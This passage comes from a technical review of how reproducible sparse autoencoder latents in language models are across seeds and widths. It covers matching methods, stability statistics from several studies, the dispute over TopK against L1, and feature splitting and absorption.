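where $P$ reorders the columns and $D$ rescales them. They adapt a theorem from the mathematics of sparse coding that gives conditions under which this must happen. Each activation has to be an exact sum of at most $k$ dictionary vectors, the data have to contain a rich enough variety of such sums, and no two different codes with at most $k$ active latents may produce the same activation. The small dictionary from the worked example earlier fails the last condition at $k = 2$, because $(2, 2)$ equals $2d_1 + 2d_2$ and also $0.5d_1 + 2.5d_3$.

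A TopK SAE limits the number of active latents by construction, but in practice it leaves some reconstruction error, and nobody can check directly whether the data are varied enough. Song and colleagues therefore treat agreement between SAEs on real models as evidence, but not a guarantee, of approximate consistency. Two runs that reconstruct the activations equally well with different latents would refute the claim that SAE training finds a unique set, and experiments that vary only the seed do find many latents without a counterpart. The model could still have a unique set that training misses, and Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist.

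**Completeness.** Finding something the model represents that the dictionary lacks would refute this premise. Reconstruction error is a hint, but it could also come from slightly inaccurate latents. A reduction in error when a latent from a wider dictionary is added is stronger evidence, and Leask and colleagues found this for some latents. Elhage and colleagues had foreseen the difficulty, since the number of neurons gives the number of features in a model with one feature per neuron, but anyone who fits a dictionary after the model is trained has to decide how many features to look for.

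Bricken and colleagues conjectured that dictionary learning would return an idealised set of "true features" if the dictionary could be unlimited in size. Smaller dictionaries would then describe roughly the same features less specifically, and the exact width would matter less. Citing an observation by Gao and colleagues, Smith objects that an SAE with unlimited width could learn one latent for every data point, which would cover all the data without explaining it. The conjecture therefore needs a criterion for when to stop widening the dictionary, and the training loss alone doesn't provide one.

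A latent that splits into parts with their own meanings would be evidence against the premise that latents are atomic. Leask and colleagues report a latent for Einstein that decomposes into directions for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. To explain why training might produce such composites, they describe a model that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough to describe any coloured shape, but each description uses two of them. A dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, needs only one at a time, so the sparsity penalty favours it. Widening a dictionary to make it more complete can therefore make it less atomic. However, the decomposition shows only that the decoder vector is roughly a sum of meaningful directions. It does not prove that the model computes with those parts, and the model might also use "Einstein" as a whole.

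Smith argues that even a perfect dictionary would list only what the model represents explicitly, while some of a system's knowledge can be tacit. A chess program may choose one move over another because of a search through thousands of positions, without any internal variable that represents the reason. Other variables may be explicit but hard to label, such as a loop counter, which corresponds to nothing in the input or output. Smith accepts that many interesting concepts have their own directions and considers SAEs useful for finding examples of worrying behaviour, but doubts guarantees that depend on having found everything.

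I think Smith is right that these are separate uses. One clear example of a deception latent would be valuable even if the dictionary were otherwise arbitrary, whereas a guarantee would need the completeness that SAEs have so far failed to show. But reproducibility still matters even if we give up on canonical units. Song and colleagues point out that ablation and steering studies also rely on latents being reasonably stable, since otherwise the results could be artefacts of one seed. They recommend that developers of shared SAEs report consistency between runs alongside reconstruction and sparsity.

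### Four grades of reproduction

"We reproduced the result" can mean at least four things when the result concerns a latent.

| Grade | What has to hold |
|---|---|
| Same number | The original checkpoint gives the published value again |
| Matching latent | Another dictionary for the same site contains a close counterpart |
| Matching effect | Intervening on the counterpart changes the model's output in the same way |
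| Conclusion without latents | The paper's wider conclusion holds in a test that uses no dictionary |

Suppose a paper claims that latent X drives refusal in a chat model. The model refuses 180 of 200 harmful requests, but only 60 when the researchers ablate X. They conclude that the model refuses because it recognises that a request is harmful. All figures in this example are invented.

A second team loads the same file, uses the same prompts and also counts 60 refusals. The claim has passed same-checkpoint reproduction, which makes a coding error or a wrong file less likely. We can't tell from this whether X is a quirk of one training run, because both teams used the product of that run.

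The second team trains an SAE with another seed and finds that the latent closest to X has a decoder cosine of 0.6. Whether this counts as a match depends on the rule. Paulo and Belrose pair latents once by encoder and once by decoder, and accept a pair only if both pairings include it with a cosine of at least 0.7. Leask and colleagues, who compared dictionaries of different widths, set their decoder threshold at 0.7 for GPT-2 but at 0.4 for Gemma Scope. The candidate fails Paulo and Belrose's rule but might pass with the 0.4 threshold, so a paper that reports a match should give its threshold.

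If the candidate fails, several latents in the second dictionary may still together do what X does. Overlap can also be lopsided, which a yes-or-no match would hide. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) compares dictionaries by distributing each latent's activation energy (its average squared activation) among the latents of the other dictionary. In a tiny model trained on children's stories, two latents from different seeds both had "mom", "dad" and "my" among their top tokens. About 99 percent of one latent's energy went to the other, but this accounted for only 55 percent of the other's total.

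Now suppose the search goes better and finds a latent Y whose decoder vector points in exactly the same direction as X's. Y could still be active on different requests from X, although Paulo and Belrose assume that latents matched by their method refer to some shared concept, even if it makes no sense to people. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that, even when both SAEs reconstruct perfectly, two latents can have a decoder cosine of 1 and never be active together, or a cosine of 0 and always be active together in the same proportion.

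They also derive what this means for ablation. If small changes to the activation affect the output in the same linear way on every input, then

$$\text{causal similarity} = \rho \times \cos(J d_X,\, J d_Y)$$

Here $\rho$ is the co-activation, the average product of the two latents' activations divided by the square root of the product of their average squares. The matrix $J$ converts a change in the activation into a change in the output. Real language models are not linear in this way, so the formula is an approximation.

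In the example, suppose X is equally active on all 200 requests and Y is active at the same strength on a random quarter of them. Then $\rho = 0.25 / \sqrt{1 \times 0.25} = 0.5$. Since the decoder vectors are identical, the cosine in the formula is 1 and the causal similarity is also 0.5. Ablating Y affects only a quarter of the requests, so we would expect about 30 fewer refusals instead of 120. The claim that X drives refusal therefore passes the test for a matching latent but fails the test for a matching effect. It would pass the second test if the intervention were steering, because adding the same multiple of either decoder vector produces exactly the same activation, regardless of the encoders. A paper that claims a match has the same effect therefore has to specify the intervention.

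The formula also allows the opposite error, in which a search by decoder cosine misses a counterpart. Two decoder vectors at right angles can produce the same change in the output if $J$ maps them to the same vector.

The evidence on what usually happens is more encouraging than these proofs of what can happen. For two GPT-2 dictionaries of different widths, Leask and colleagues found that decoder similarity accounted for 87 percent of the variance in activation similarity among pairs of latents with a decoder cosine above 0.5. Bricken and colleagues compared latents from two separately trained one-layer models and found a pair with an activation correlation of 0.98 but a negative correlation between their direct effects on next-token scores. Both latents were active on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations, and both strongly predicted the full stop that follows. Their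 effects differed only on tokens that were implausible anyway. When the researchers measured the effect on the token that actually came next, pairs with similar activations generally had similar effects. This result may not carry over to deeper models, where later layers can transform a latent's effect.

Finally, even if every new dictionary contains a close match for X and ablating it always leaves about 60 refusals, the conclusion that the model recognises harm could still be wrong. The second team can test it without a dictionary by writing harmless requests with violent vocabulary, such as how to kill a frozen computer process, and harmful requests in mild language. If the model refuses the harmless requests and answers the harmful ones, it is probably reacting to vocabulary, and so were X and its counterparts. Song and colleagues point out more generally that highly consistent dictionaries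 can still give plausible explanations that are unfaithful to the model.

A conclusion can also hold up when the latent isn't found in other dictionaries. If the paper's claim were only that one direction at this layer controls refusal, the team could subtract the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones, then remove the resulting direction from the model's activations. If refusals fell sharply and the model's other answers were unharmed, that would support the claim even if no other dictionary contained anything like X.

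## Whether the same latents reappear under another seed

Suppose an SAE is trained twice on the same activations, in the same order, with only the random starting weights changed. If training finds something definite in the language model, the two dictionaries should contain the same latents, numbered differently. Several groups have run this experiment, and their main results range from 30 percent agreement to more than 90, partly because they use different criteria for counting two latents as the same.

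### Pairing the latents of two dictionaries

Researchers start by computing the decoder cosine between every latent of dictionary A and every latent of dictionary B. With two latents in each, the results might look like this:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Nearest-neighbour matching takes the largest number in each row, which matches both A1 and A2 to B1. The average of their cosines, called the mean maximum cosine similarity, is 0.85. The method is fast, but here it counts B1 twice and ignores B2.

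Hungarian matching gives each latent only one partner and finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. Pairing A1 with B1 and A2 with B2 gives 1.2, while the crossed pairing gives 1.4, so the algorithm selects the crossed pairing even though A1 is then not matched with its closest neighbour. Computing time grows with the cube of the dictionary width. Song and colleagues needed a few hours on a multi-core processor to compare two dictionaries of 65,536 latents.

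They summarise the result in a single number, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC):

$$\text{PW-MCC}(A, A') = \frac{1}{M}\,\max_{\pi}\,\sum_{i=1}^{M} \left|\cos(d_i,\, d'_{\pi(i)})\right|$$

Here $\pi$ runs over all one-to-one pairings of the $M$ latents. In the example, PW-MCC is 1.4 / 2 = 0.7. With the absolute value, two vectors pointing in opposite directions count as a perfect match. This can slightly overstate the similarity of SAEs, because their activations can't be negative, so two such latents would push the model in opposite directions.

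PW-MCC is an average, so it doesn't show how the agreement is distributed. It is 0.8 if every pair has a cosine of 0.8, but also if four fifths of the latents are identical to their partners and the rest are orthogonal to theirs. Other researchers therefore count the latents whose cosine with their match reaches a threshold, usually 0.7. In the example, both latents of A reach it under nearest-neighbour matching, but only A2 does under Hungarian matching.

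In practice, the choice between nearest-neighbour and Hungarian matching matters much less than the example suggests. Paulo and Belrose got nearly the same share of matched latents with both methods, and when Gerasimov and colleagues switched from nearest neighbours to Hungarian matching, the two sets of matched latents overlapped by 98 percent. Differences between studies may be better explained by whether they also require encoder vectors to match. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the mean maximum cosine, the share of latents above 0.7, and the stricter share that match in both encoder and decoder, which makes its results easier to compare with those of other studies.

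The threshold of 0.7 is a convention, but it is far above chance. The cosine between two random directions in $n$ dimensions is typically around $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the best of $M$ random candidates reaches roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln M}{n}}$$

For 16,384 latents and the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, this comes to 0.16. Paulo and Belrose also found that their matched pairs fell into two groups by cosine similarity, close counterparts and nearly unrelated latents. The average cosine was 0.72 when matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave a latent the same partner, and 0.33 when they gave it different ones.

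### How many latents come back

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M, using 8 billion tokens from the model's training text. Under their strict matching rule, 42 percent of the latents in one SAE had a counterpart in a second SAE trained with a different seed. For an SAE with 131,000 latents trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent.

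Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M and found that about 35 percent of the latents in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42 percent chance of reappearing in each new run, only about 1 percent would miss all eight, since $0.58^8 \approx 0.013$. Latents must therefore differ greatly in how reliably they reappear. The share found in only one run fell slowly as more seeds were added, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

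Gerasimov and colleagues measured this reliability for each latent. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active on each token. All 96 saw the same billion tokens in the same order. They took one SAE as the anchor and, for each of its latents, calculated the share of the other 95 SAEs that contained a decoder vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the latent's own. This share is the latent's reappearance probability.

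On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 percent of runs. About 52 percent of latents were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95 percent of runs, and 10 percent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 percent. These figures imply that the remaining 38 percent reappeared in about 60 percent of runs on average, so a single attempt to replicate one of them would fail about 40 percent of the time.

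Paulo and Belrose's 42 percent is comparable to the 75 percent figure, because both are the share of latents one would expect to find in a single new run. The 52 percent figure is the share that meet a stricter criterion, coming back nearly every time.

| Study | Model and site | Width | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, MLP | 131K | Encoder and decoder both match | 30% |
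| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, MLP | 32K | Encoder and decoder both match | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream | 16K | Decoder matches | 75% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, residual stream | 16K | Average cosine (PW-MCC) | 0.80 |

The studies differ in several ways, so nobody can attribute the gap between 42 and 75 percent to a single cause. The encoder requirement can only lower the figure. Where in the model the SAE is trained may also matter, but the direction of the effect varies between models. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement for MLP SAEs than for residual-stream SAEs on GPT-2 and SmolLM, but not on Pythia.

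Wider SAEs usually agree less across seeds. Paulo and Belrose found this on Pythia-160M, and *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that 92 percent of latents matched across seeds at a width of 512, 87 percent at 4,096 and 55 percent at 32,768. The widest of these SAEs also had 64 active latents per token ($k$) instead of 32. This probably accounts for some of the drop, since Paulo and Belrose found that a higher $k$ reduces agreement, as did Gerasimov and colleagues.

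The effect of width on stability varies by model and layer. Gerasimov and colleagues increased the width from 16 thousand to 65 thousand latents on three models. The share of unstable latents rose from 6 to 47 percent at layer 7 of Pythia-160M but fell from 22 to 9 percent at layer 4 of GPT-2. At layer 7 of GPT-2, 8 percent of latents were unstable and 45 percent were stable at the smallest width in this sweep, compared with 10 and 52 percent in the main experiment, so differences of a few points between studies mean little.

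The Gemma 2 2B results in that sweep are the most relevant to papers based on Gemma Scope. At layer 12 and a width of 16 thousand, 1.3 percent of latents were unstable and no more than 56 percent were stable. At a width of 65 thousand, the figures were 2.4 and 48 percent. The numbers are a rough guide, because these SAEs were TopK and Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU. They suggest that a latent in a dictionary of this kind is seldom unique to one training run, but that one can't count on finding it in another.

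### Which latents are stable

Latents that are active more often tend to be more reproducible. Song and colleagues matched latents between two TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M and sorted the pairs by how often they were active. The rarest pairs, active fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens, had an average cosine similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent. In Paulo and Belrose's data, latents with counterparts in all eight other runs were also mostly frequent ones, but a substantial number of latents without a counterpart were active even more often.

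To explain the general trend, Song and colleagues built synthetic data in which some groups of features occur much more often than others and the SAE has too few latents for all of them. The number of latents the SAE gave a group grew roughly as the group's frequency to the power 1.34, so a group ten times as frequent as another would get about 22 times as many latents. Rare groups had far fewer latents than features, and different runs covered these groups differently.

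This could matter for applied work, because the concepts an auditor cares about may well be rare. Song and colleagues say that a preference for consistent latents might lead researchers to overlook concepts such as minority groups and low-resource languages.

Counting matches gives a latent active once in a million tokens the same weight as one active all the time. The energy-based comparison by Suvorikova and colleagues gives rare latents less weight, but in larger dictionaries low-energy latents still accounted for a substantial part of the remaining disagreement between seeds.

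Stable and unstable latents also have different kinds of labels. In Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionary, typical labels of unstable latents refer to the letters "Tor" or "wr" at the start of a word, while those of stable latents refer to reflexive pronouns or to phrases such as "so as to". Among latents whose labels scored above 0.7 for detection, the word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of the labels of unstable latents and 11 percent of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4 and 32 percent, respectively. In a test of 100 labels, GPT-5 identified which group each label came from with 88 percent accuracy, using only the labels.

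However, a latent with a good label may not reappear under another seed. In one of Paulo and Belrose's SAEs, a latent was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.865. Its assigned partner in the second SAE was active on single characters inside longer words, and the alignment between the two was only 0.10. Someone who trained only the second SAE would probably not have learned that the model distinguishes such citations.

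Conversely, a latent can have a convincing label but reflect nothing the model has learned. Gerasimov and colleagues tested for this by training SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Agreement between seeds collapsed, and most latents were unstable over a wide range of thresholds. Detection scores for the labels would not have revealed the problem, since many of the latents scored high, perhaps because even a random network passes on information about which token it is reading.

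Matched latents with high cosine similarity usually have similar labels too. Song and colleagues had a language model rate the similarity of matched latents' labels from 1 to 10. Pairs with cosines above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and those below 0.11 averaged 1.7. Each average is based on only 20 pairs, but the difference is large.

Gerasimov and colleagues also measured how much the unstable latents contribute by deleting random sets of latents from the SAE's code and checking how well the rest reconstructed the activation. They deleted four unstable latents for every stable one, because unstable latents were active less often (on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 percent for stable ones). Deleting the unstable latents still hardly affected the reconstruction, while deleting the stable ones damaged it badly. GPT-2's prediction loss showed the same pattern when they fed the reduced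 reconstructions back into the model.

This is reassuring for claims about the model's average behaviour, but the test is less informative about rare behaviour because the loss is averaged over ordinary text. An unstable latent that determines the model's answer to one unusual request would barely change that average.

### Undertrained dictionaries

Some of the disagreement between seeds comes from stopping training too early. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. The reconstruction loss had stopped improving by epoch 20, when decoder vectors from different runs were still no more alike than those of random dictionaries (a similarity of about 0.30). The similarity between runs then rose for more than a thousand epochs before levelling off at 0.73.

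Liu also found that high agreement between seeds early in training can be misleading. Reinitialising dead units raised agreement to 0.888 at epoch 10, but it then fell below that of SAEs trained without reinitialisation. Liu attributes the spike to the training procedure, not to anything the SAEs had learned about the model.

*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* addresses this concern with a benchmark that compares every stability score with the value for random dictionaries. When SAEs were trained with limited compute on a reused set of stored activations, reconstruction appeared to have converged while decoder similarity was still within 1.5 percent of chance. Longer training raised decoder similarity, but agreement in when the latents were active and what effects they had lagged behind. A good decoder match may therefore overstate how similar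 two latents are.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens to find out how much text an SAE needs. They used Paulo and Belrose's strict rule to compare each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. The table gives their results for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. BatchTopK is a TopK variant that fixes the average number of active latents over a batch instead of the number on each token.

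| SAE type | Tokens | Encoder and decoder pairings agree | Both cosines also above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83% | 41% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |

The SAEs trained on 25 and 50 million tokens already reconstructed activations about as well as the reference SAE. Most of their latents also had an identifiable match in the reference, but often only a loose one. In one poorly aligned pair, the latent from the SAE trained on 5 million tokens was active on the word "average" and nearby statistical expressions, while its match in the reference was active on mathematical formatting and LaTeX code. In a closely aligned pair, the two latents had nearly identical labels describing comparative adjectives and adverbs.

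These figures do not isolate the effect of the seed. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the latent has the same index in both SAEs (2782 in one pair, 1507 in the other). With tens of thousands of latents, such matches would be very unlikely unless the SAEs had started from the same weights. If they did, SAEs with different seeds might agree even less.

More training reduces the disagreement but does not eliminate it. Gerasimov and colleagues extended training on GPT-2 from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share dropped quickly, then settled near 8 percent, while the stable share kept rising ever more slowly. Gemma Scope's SAEs were trained on 4 billion tokens or more, so this plateau is more relevant to them than the very low figures for SAEs trained on a few million.

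### The dispute over TopK

Researchers disagree about whether TopK makes latents less likely to reappear under another seed. Paulo and Belrose compared several types of SAE on GPT-2 and found more agreement between seeds for ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. They also cite earlier work, including that of Leask and colleagues, in which more than 90 percent of latents matched between SAEs trained on GPT-2 with different seeds. Those SAEs were smaller and used ReLU.

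They explain that the SAE loss has many local optima, solutions that no small change of the weights can improve, so different starting points can lead to different solutions. TopK may add to this because it is discontinuous. With k = 64, a tiny change in the encoder's output can move a latent from 65th place to 64th, and its contribution then jumps from zero to its full value.

Gerasimov and colleagues compared SAEs with 16,384 latents each at layer 7 of GPT-2, and their results support Paulo and Belrose. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

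| SAE type | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 76% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60% | 3.8% |

Gerasimov and colleagues report that L1 gives more stable latents but worse reconstruction at similar sparsity. The difference in reconstruction doesn't fully explain the difference in stability, though. The L1 SAE with an L0 of 91 and the TopK SAE with an L0 of 32 have almost the same explained variance, and the L1 SAE is still clearly more stable, although it has nearly three times as many active latents. JumpReLU, the type used in Gemma Scope, has far fewer unstable latents than TopK at comparable sparsity.

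Song and colleagues found the opposite ranking. They trained seven types of SAE on the residual stream at layer 8 of Pythia-160M, using 500 million tokens and 16,384 latents. TopK and BatchTopK had the highest PW-MCC, about 0.80 for TopK. The ReLU SAEs had many rarely active latents that matched poorly between seeds, which lowered their average.

They attribute this to TopK suiting the uniqueness theorem from the previous section. They tested it on synthetic data with 16 known features in 8 dimensions, with three features present at a time. The TopK dictionary matched the true directions with an average cosine of 0.97, while the ReLU dictionary peaked at 0.72 and then drifted down to 0.63. However, TopK had an advantage in this test because it was set to the true number of features present at a time. Nobody knows that number for a language model, or whether there is a single one.

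Paulo and Belrose's 30 percent figure came from a TopK SAE, but a preprint of *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) cited it as a figure for standard SAEs, which made the contrast with TopK look sharper. The published version drops the words "for Standard SAEs" and adds that TopK is not necessarily the best choice by other criteria.

Both rankings may be correct for the SAEs each group tested. Song and colleagues searched for the settings that gave each type its highest PW-MCC, while Gerasimov and colleagues compared types at given levels of sparsity. The two groups' ReLU SAEs also seem to have been quite different. Those on Pythia had a long tail of rare, inconsistent latents, while under 1 percent of those on GPT-2 were unstable. Gerasimov and colleagues trained with an extra loss term that revives dead latents, which may have prevented such a tail.

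Ghosh and colleagues' results on Gemma 2 2B also favour ReLU, but the comparison is hardly fair because some of their ReLU SAEs had more than a thousand latents active per token, compared with 80 or 160 for BatchTopK. On balance, the evidence that L1 is more stable is somewhat stronger, because two groups found this independently, though both used GPT-2.

Song and colleagues accept that perfect agreement on every latent is hard to achieve. They argue that even if a dictionary is merely a useful decomposition, it is more useful when its parts are demonstrably stable. They see value in exploring a single run but want claims about causation or safety to be backed by measured stability. Paulo and Belrose could accept most of this. The remaining dispute is about how much stability a developer can get by choosing a better SAE type and settings.

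### Why equally good dictionaries differ

Two runs can reach different local optima, but that doesn't explain why the optima differ so much. Paulo and Belrose say one might have expected them to share more latents. One reason they don't is spare capacity. When Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on synthetic data with only 80 features, the latents matched the true features well, at 0.95, but matched each other across runs at only 0.77. Several slightly different latents could represent the same feature about equally well, and each run learned a different selection of them.

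Other proposals focus on the encoder. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) hypothesizes that a simple encoder computes poor activations during training, and that updating the dictionary from these errors makes runs diverge. *Aligned Training* (2026) points out that each latent's encoder and decoder vectors can move independently, which leaves more room for different solutions. Both papers offer training methods that raise agreement between runs.

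Gerasimov and colleagues propose a geometric explanation, in which the runs find the same region of activation space but divide it up differently. Suppose dictionary A consists of the three coordinate axes, $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and dictionary B consists of

$$b_1 = \left(-\tfrac13, \tfrac23, \tfrac23\right), \quad b_2 = \left(\tfrac23, -\tfrac13, \tfrac23\right), \quad b_3 = \left(\tfrac23, \tfrac23, -\tfrac13\right)$$

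The vectors in each dictionary have length one and are at right angles to each other. The cosine between an axis and a vector of B is one of that vector's coordinates, so the best cosine for every latent is 2/3. The share of common latents is therefore zero at a threshold of 0.7 and 100% at 0.65. PW-MCC is 0.67, even though both dictionaries span the same three-dimensional space.

The training loss may not favor either dictionary. The activation $(2, 2, 1)$ has the code $(2, 2, 1)$ in A and $(\tfrac43, \tfrac43, \tfrac73)$ in B. Both codes reconstruct it exactly with three active latents, and both have latent activations that add up to 5. The two dictionaries therefore have the same loss on this activation, whether the SAE uses an L1 penalty, a count of active latents or TopK with $k = 3$.

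Sparser data can break the tie. A can represent the activation $(1, 0, 0)$ with a single latent, while B would need $-\tfrac13$ of $b_1$, which an SAE cannot supply because latent activations are never negative. If the text often contains the first feature without the other two, training will favour A. The seed can determine which latents the SAE learns when features rarely occur apart, or when the SAE has too few latents to give each feature its own.

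To see whether real SAEs behave like this, Gerasimov and colleagues measured the effective rank of the unstable latents on GPT-2. Effective rank is roughly the number of dimensions that a set of vectors uses. In sets of equal size, it was 59 to 65 percent of the model's 768 dimensions for unstable latents and about 80 percent for stable ones. The unstable latents thus occupy a smaller space, but it still has about 450 to 500 dimensions, so the three-dimensional example is a great simplification.

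The unstable latents also occupied a similar space in each run. The main directions of one run's unstable latents accounted for another run's unstable latents almost as well as that run's own main directions did. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable latents from their decoder vectors worked about as well on another seed as on its own. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unstable latents it found with the share of its picks that were right, reached about 0.7. Something about the model or the data therefore makes certain regions of activation space prone to unstable latents across seeds.

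The researchers then built a synthetic case with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Of these, 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features, and the researchers trained TopK SAEs with different seeds to recover the features. The 80 general features reappeared almost every time, while those in the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25. As a group, however, the latents for the plane covered a more similar space across seeds than expected by chance.

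The experiment shows that crowding features into a low-dimensional space is enough to produce unstable latents, but not that the latents only rotate within the plane. Two latents count as a match if their cosine is at least 0.7, which allows them to be up to 46 degrees apart. If each SAE had placed 20 latents at random angles in the plane, more than 99 percent of them would have had a match in the next run. Either the SAEs put far fewer latents there, or many of those latents pointed partly outside it.

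Gerasimov and colleagues present the mechanism as a possible cause of unstable latents and do not claim that it accounts for every one in a real model. They could partly recover the features in the plane by clustering what the SAE had left unexplained, but only because they knew how many features to look for. When they put the recovered directions back into the SAE and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction did not improve.

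Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) give a related explanation, based on curved concepts, in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* They find that in Llama 3.1 8B, days of the week form a loop in activation space and colours lie on a curved surface, with similar colours close together. Moving an activation along the loop or surface, for example from Wednesday to Thursday, changes the model's predictions smoothly. A single direction cannot describe a loop, so an SAE has to use several latents.

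An SAE can represent a loop in activation space in two ways. A small fixed group of latents can span the whole space that contains the loop, or each latent can cover one stretch of it, which Bhalla and colleagues call tiling. They find that in practice SAEs tend to mix the two, with many redundant latents active at once. Either way, several solutions may be equally good. For example, if three latents cover a circle at 0, 120 and 240 degrees in one run and at 60, 180 and 300 degrees in another, the best cosine similarity for each latent across runs is 0.5. None would match at a threshold of 0.7, although both sets cover the circle equally well.

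Bhalla and colleagues conclude that disagreement between seeds need not mean that either dictionary is wrong. Their account fits concepts with a natural order or cycle, such as dates, temperatures and colours. It is less clear whether it fits most of the unstable latents on GPT-2, whose labels mainly concern spelling fragments. Words beginning with "Tor" and words beginning with "Tro" do not lie on an obvious continuum, though the model might still represent many such fragments in a shared space with fewer dimensions than fragments.

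## How latents change with the width of the dictionary

A dictionary's width is the number of latents it has to describe a model's activations, and this number is the same across runs that differ only in seed. Gemma Scope has dictionaries of seven widths at one layer of Gemma 2 2B, so two papers about that layer may use dictionaries that differ in size by a factor of 64. A wider dictionary has more latents, and the extra latents also change which inputs activate the others.

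### Splitting and absorption

Bricken and colleagues found a latent that was active on text in base64, an encoding that writes arbitrary data as letters and digits. In a wider dictionary, three latents replaced it, one for letters, one for digits and one for base64 that encodes ASCII text, a change known as feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a similar division in Gemma Scope. In a dictionary with 16 thousand latents at layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B, latent 7112 is active on tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and latent 7657 on tokens that begin with a capital "L".

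Chanin and colleagues don't consider this a serious problem, since both latents are easy to recognise and a user can combine them. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) are more worried in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. If a latent for punctuation splits into latents for commas, full stops and question marks, the dictionary no longer has a latent for punctuation in general, although the language model may use that concept. The punctuation direction remains only as a component of each narrow latent's decoder vector.

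In feature absorption, the broad latent survives but has gaps. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* gives the example of a latent for tokens that start with L, with a number of exceptions, and a "lion" latent that represents both the animal and the initial letter. To see why training favours this, let the direction for "starts with L" be $(1, 0)$ and the direction for "lion" be $(0, 1)$. The token "lamp" then has the activation $(1, 0)$ and "lion" has $(1, 1)$. Two dictionaries reconstruct both tokens exactly:

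| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder vector of latent 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Decoder vector of latent 2 | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Code for "lamp" | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Code for "lion" | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |

For "lion", the second dictionary uses one active latent instead of two, and its activations add up to 1.41 instead of 2. Absorption therefore lowers both the number of active latents and the L1 penalty, and it doesn't worsen reconstruction because "lion" never occurs without its initial L. An SAE with four latents, trained on synthetic data for the post, learned the same solution. In a variant where the narrower feature appeared without the broader one 5 percent of the time, absorption was slight under a mild L1 penalty but strong under one four times as large.

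Absorption requires a specific latent that can be active in place of the general one, and wider dictionaries have more specific latents. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs of increasing width on a small language model trained on children's stories. In the SAE with 300 latents, one latent was active on female words such as "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In the SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent was no longer active on "Lily", which had its own latent.

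Chanin and colleagues traced a case in Gemma Scope in more detail. In a layer 3 dictionary with 16 thousand latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 detects tokens that start with S fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81. But on "short", a word the model can spell, it is inactive, and latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", is active instead. The decoder vector of latent 1085 has a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction that a simple classifier uses to recognise an initial S, about a fifth of the figure for latent 6510. But latent 1085 is about five times as strongly active, so it contributes about as much along that direction. Ablating it damaged the model's ability to name the first letter far more than ablating any other latent. After the researchers removed the classifier's direction from latent 1085, ablating it no longer had a significant effect. The first-letter information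 had evidently moved into the latent for the word.

All the SAEs tested showed some absorption, and in Gemma Scope it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. The measure probably understates absorption, because it counts a token only if the main latents are completely inactive and a single other latent dominates. It also doesn't work beyond layer 17, where attention has already moved the information about the letter to another position. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of benchmarks for SAEs, notes that absorption is often partial, with the main latent still weakly active. A latent for initial S might respond to 95 percent of the tokens that start with S and miss an arbitrary 5 percent. Its top examples in a feature browser would all fit the label, so they wouldn't show the missed tokens.

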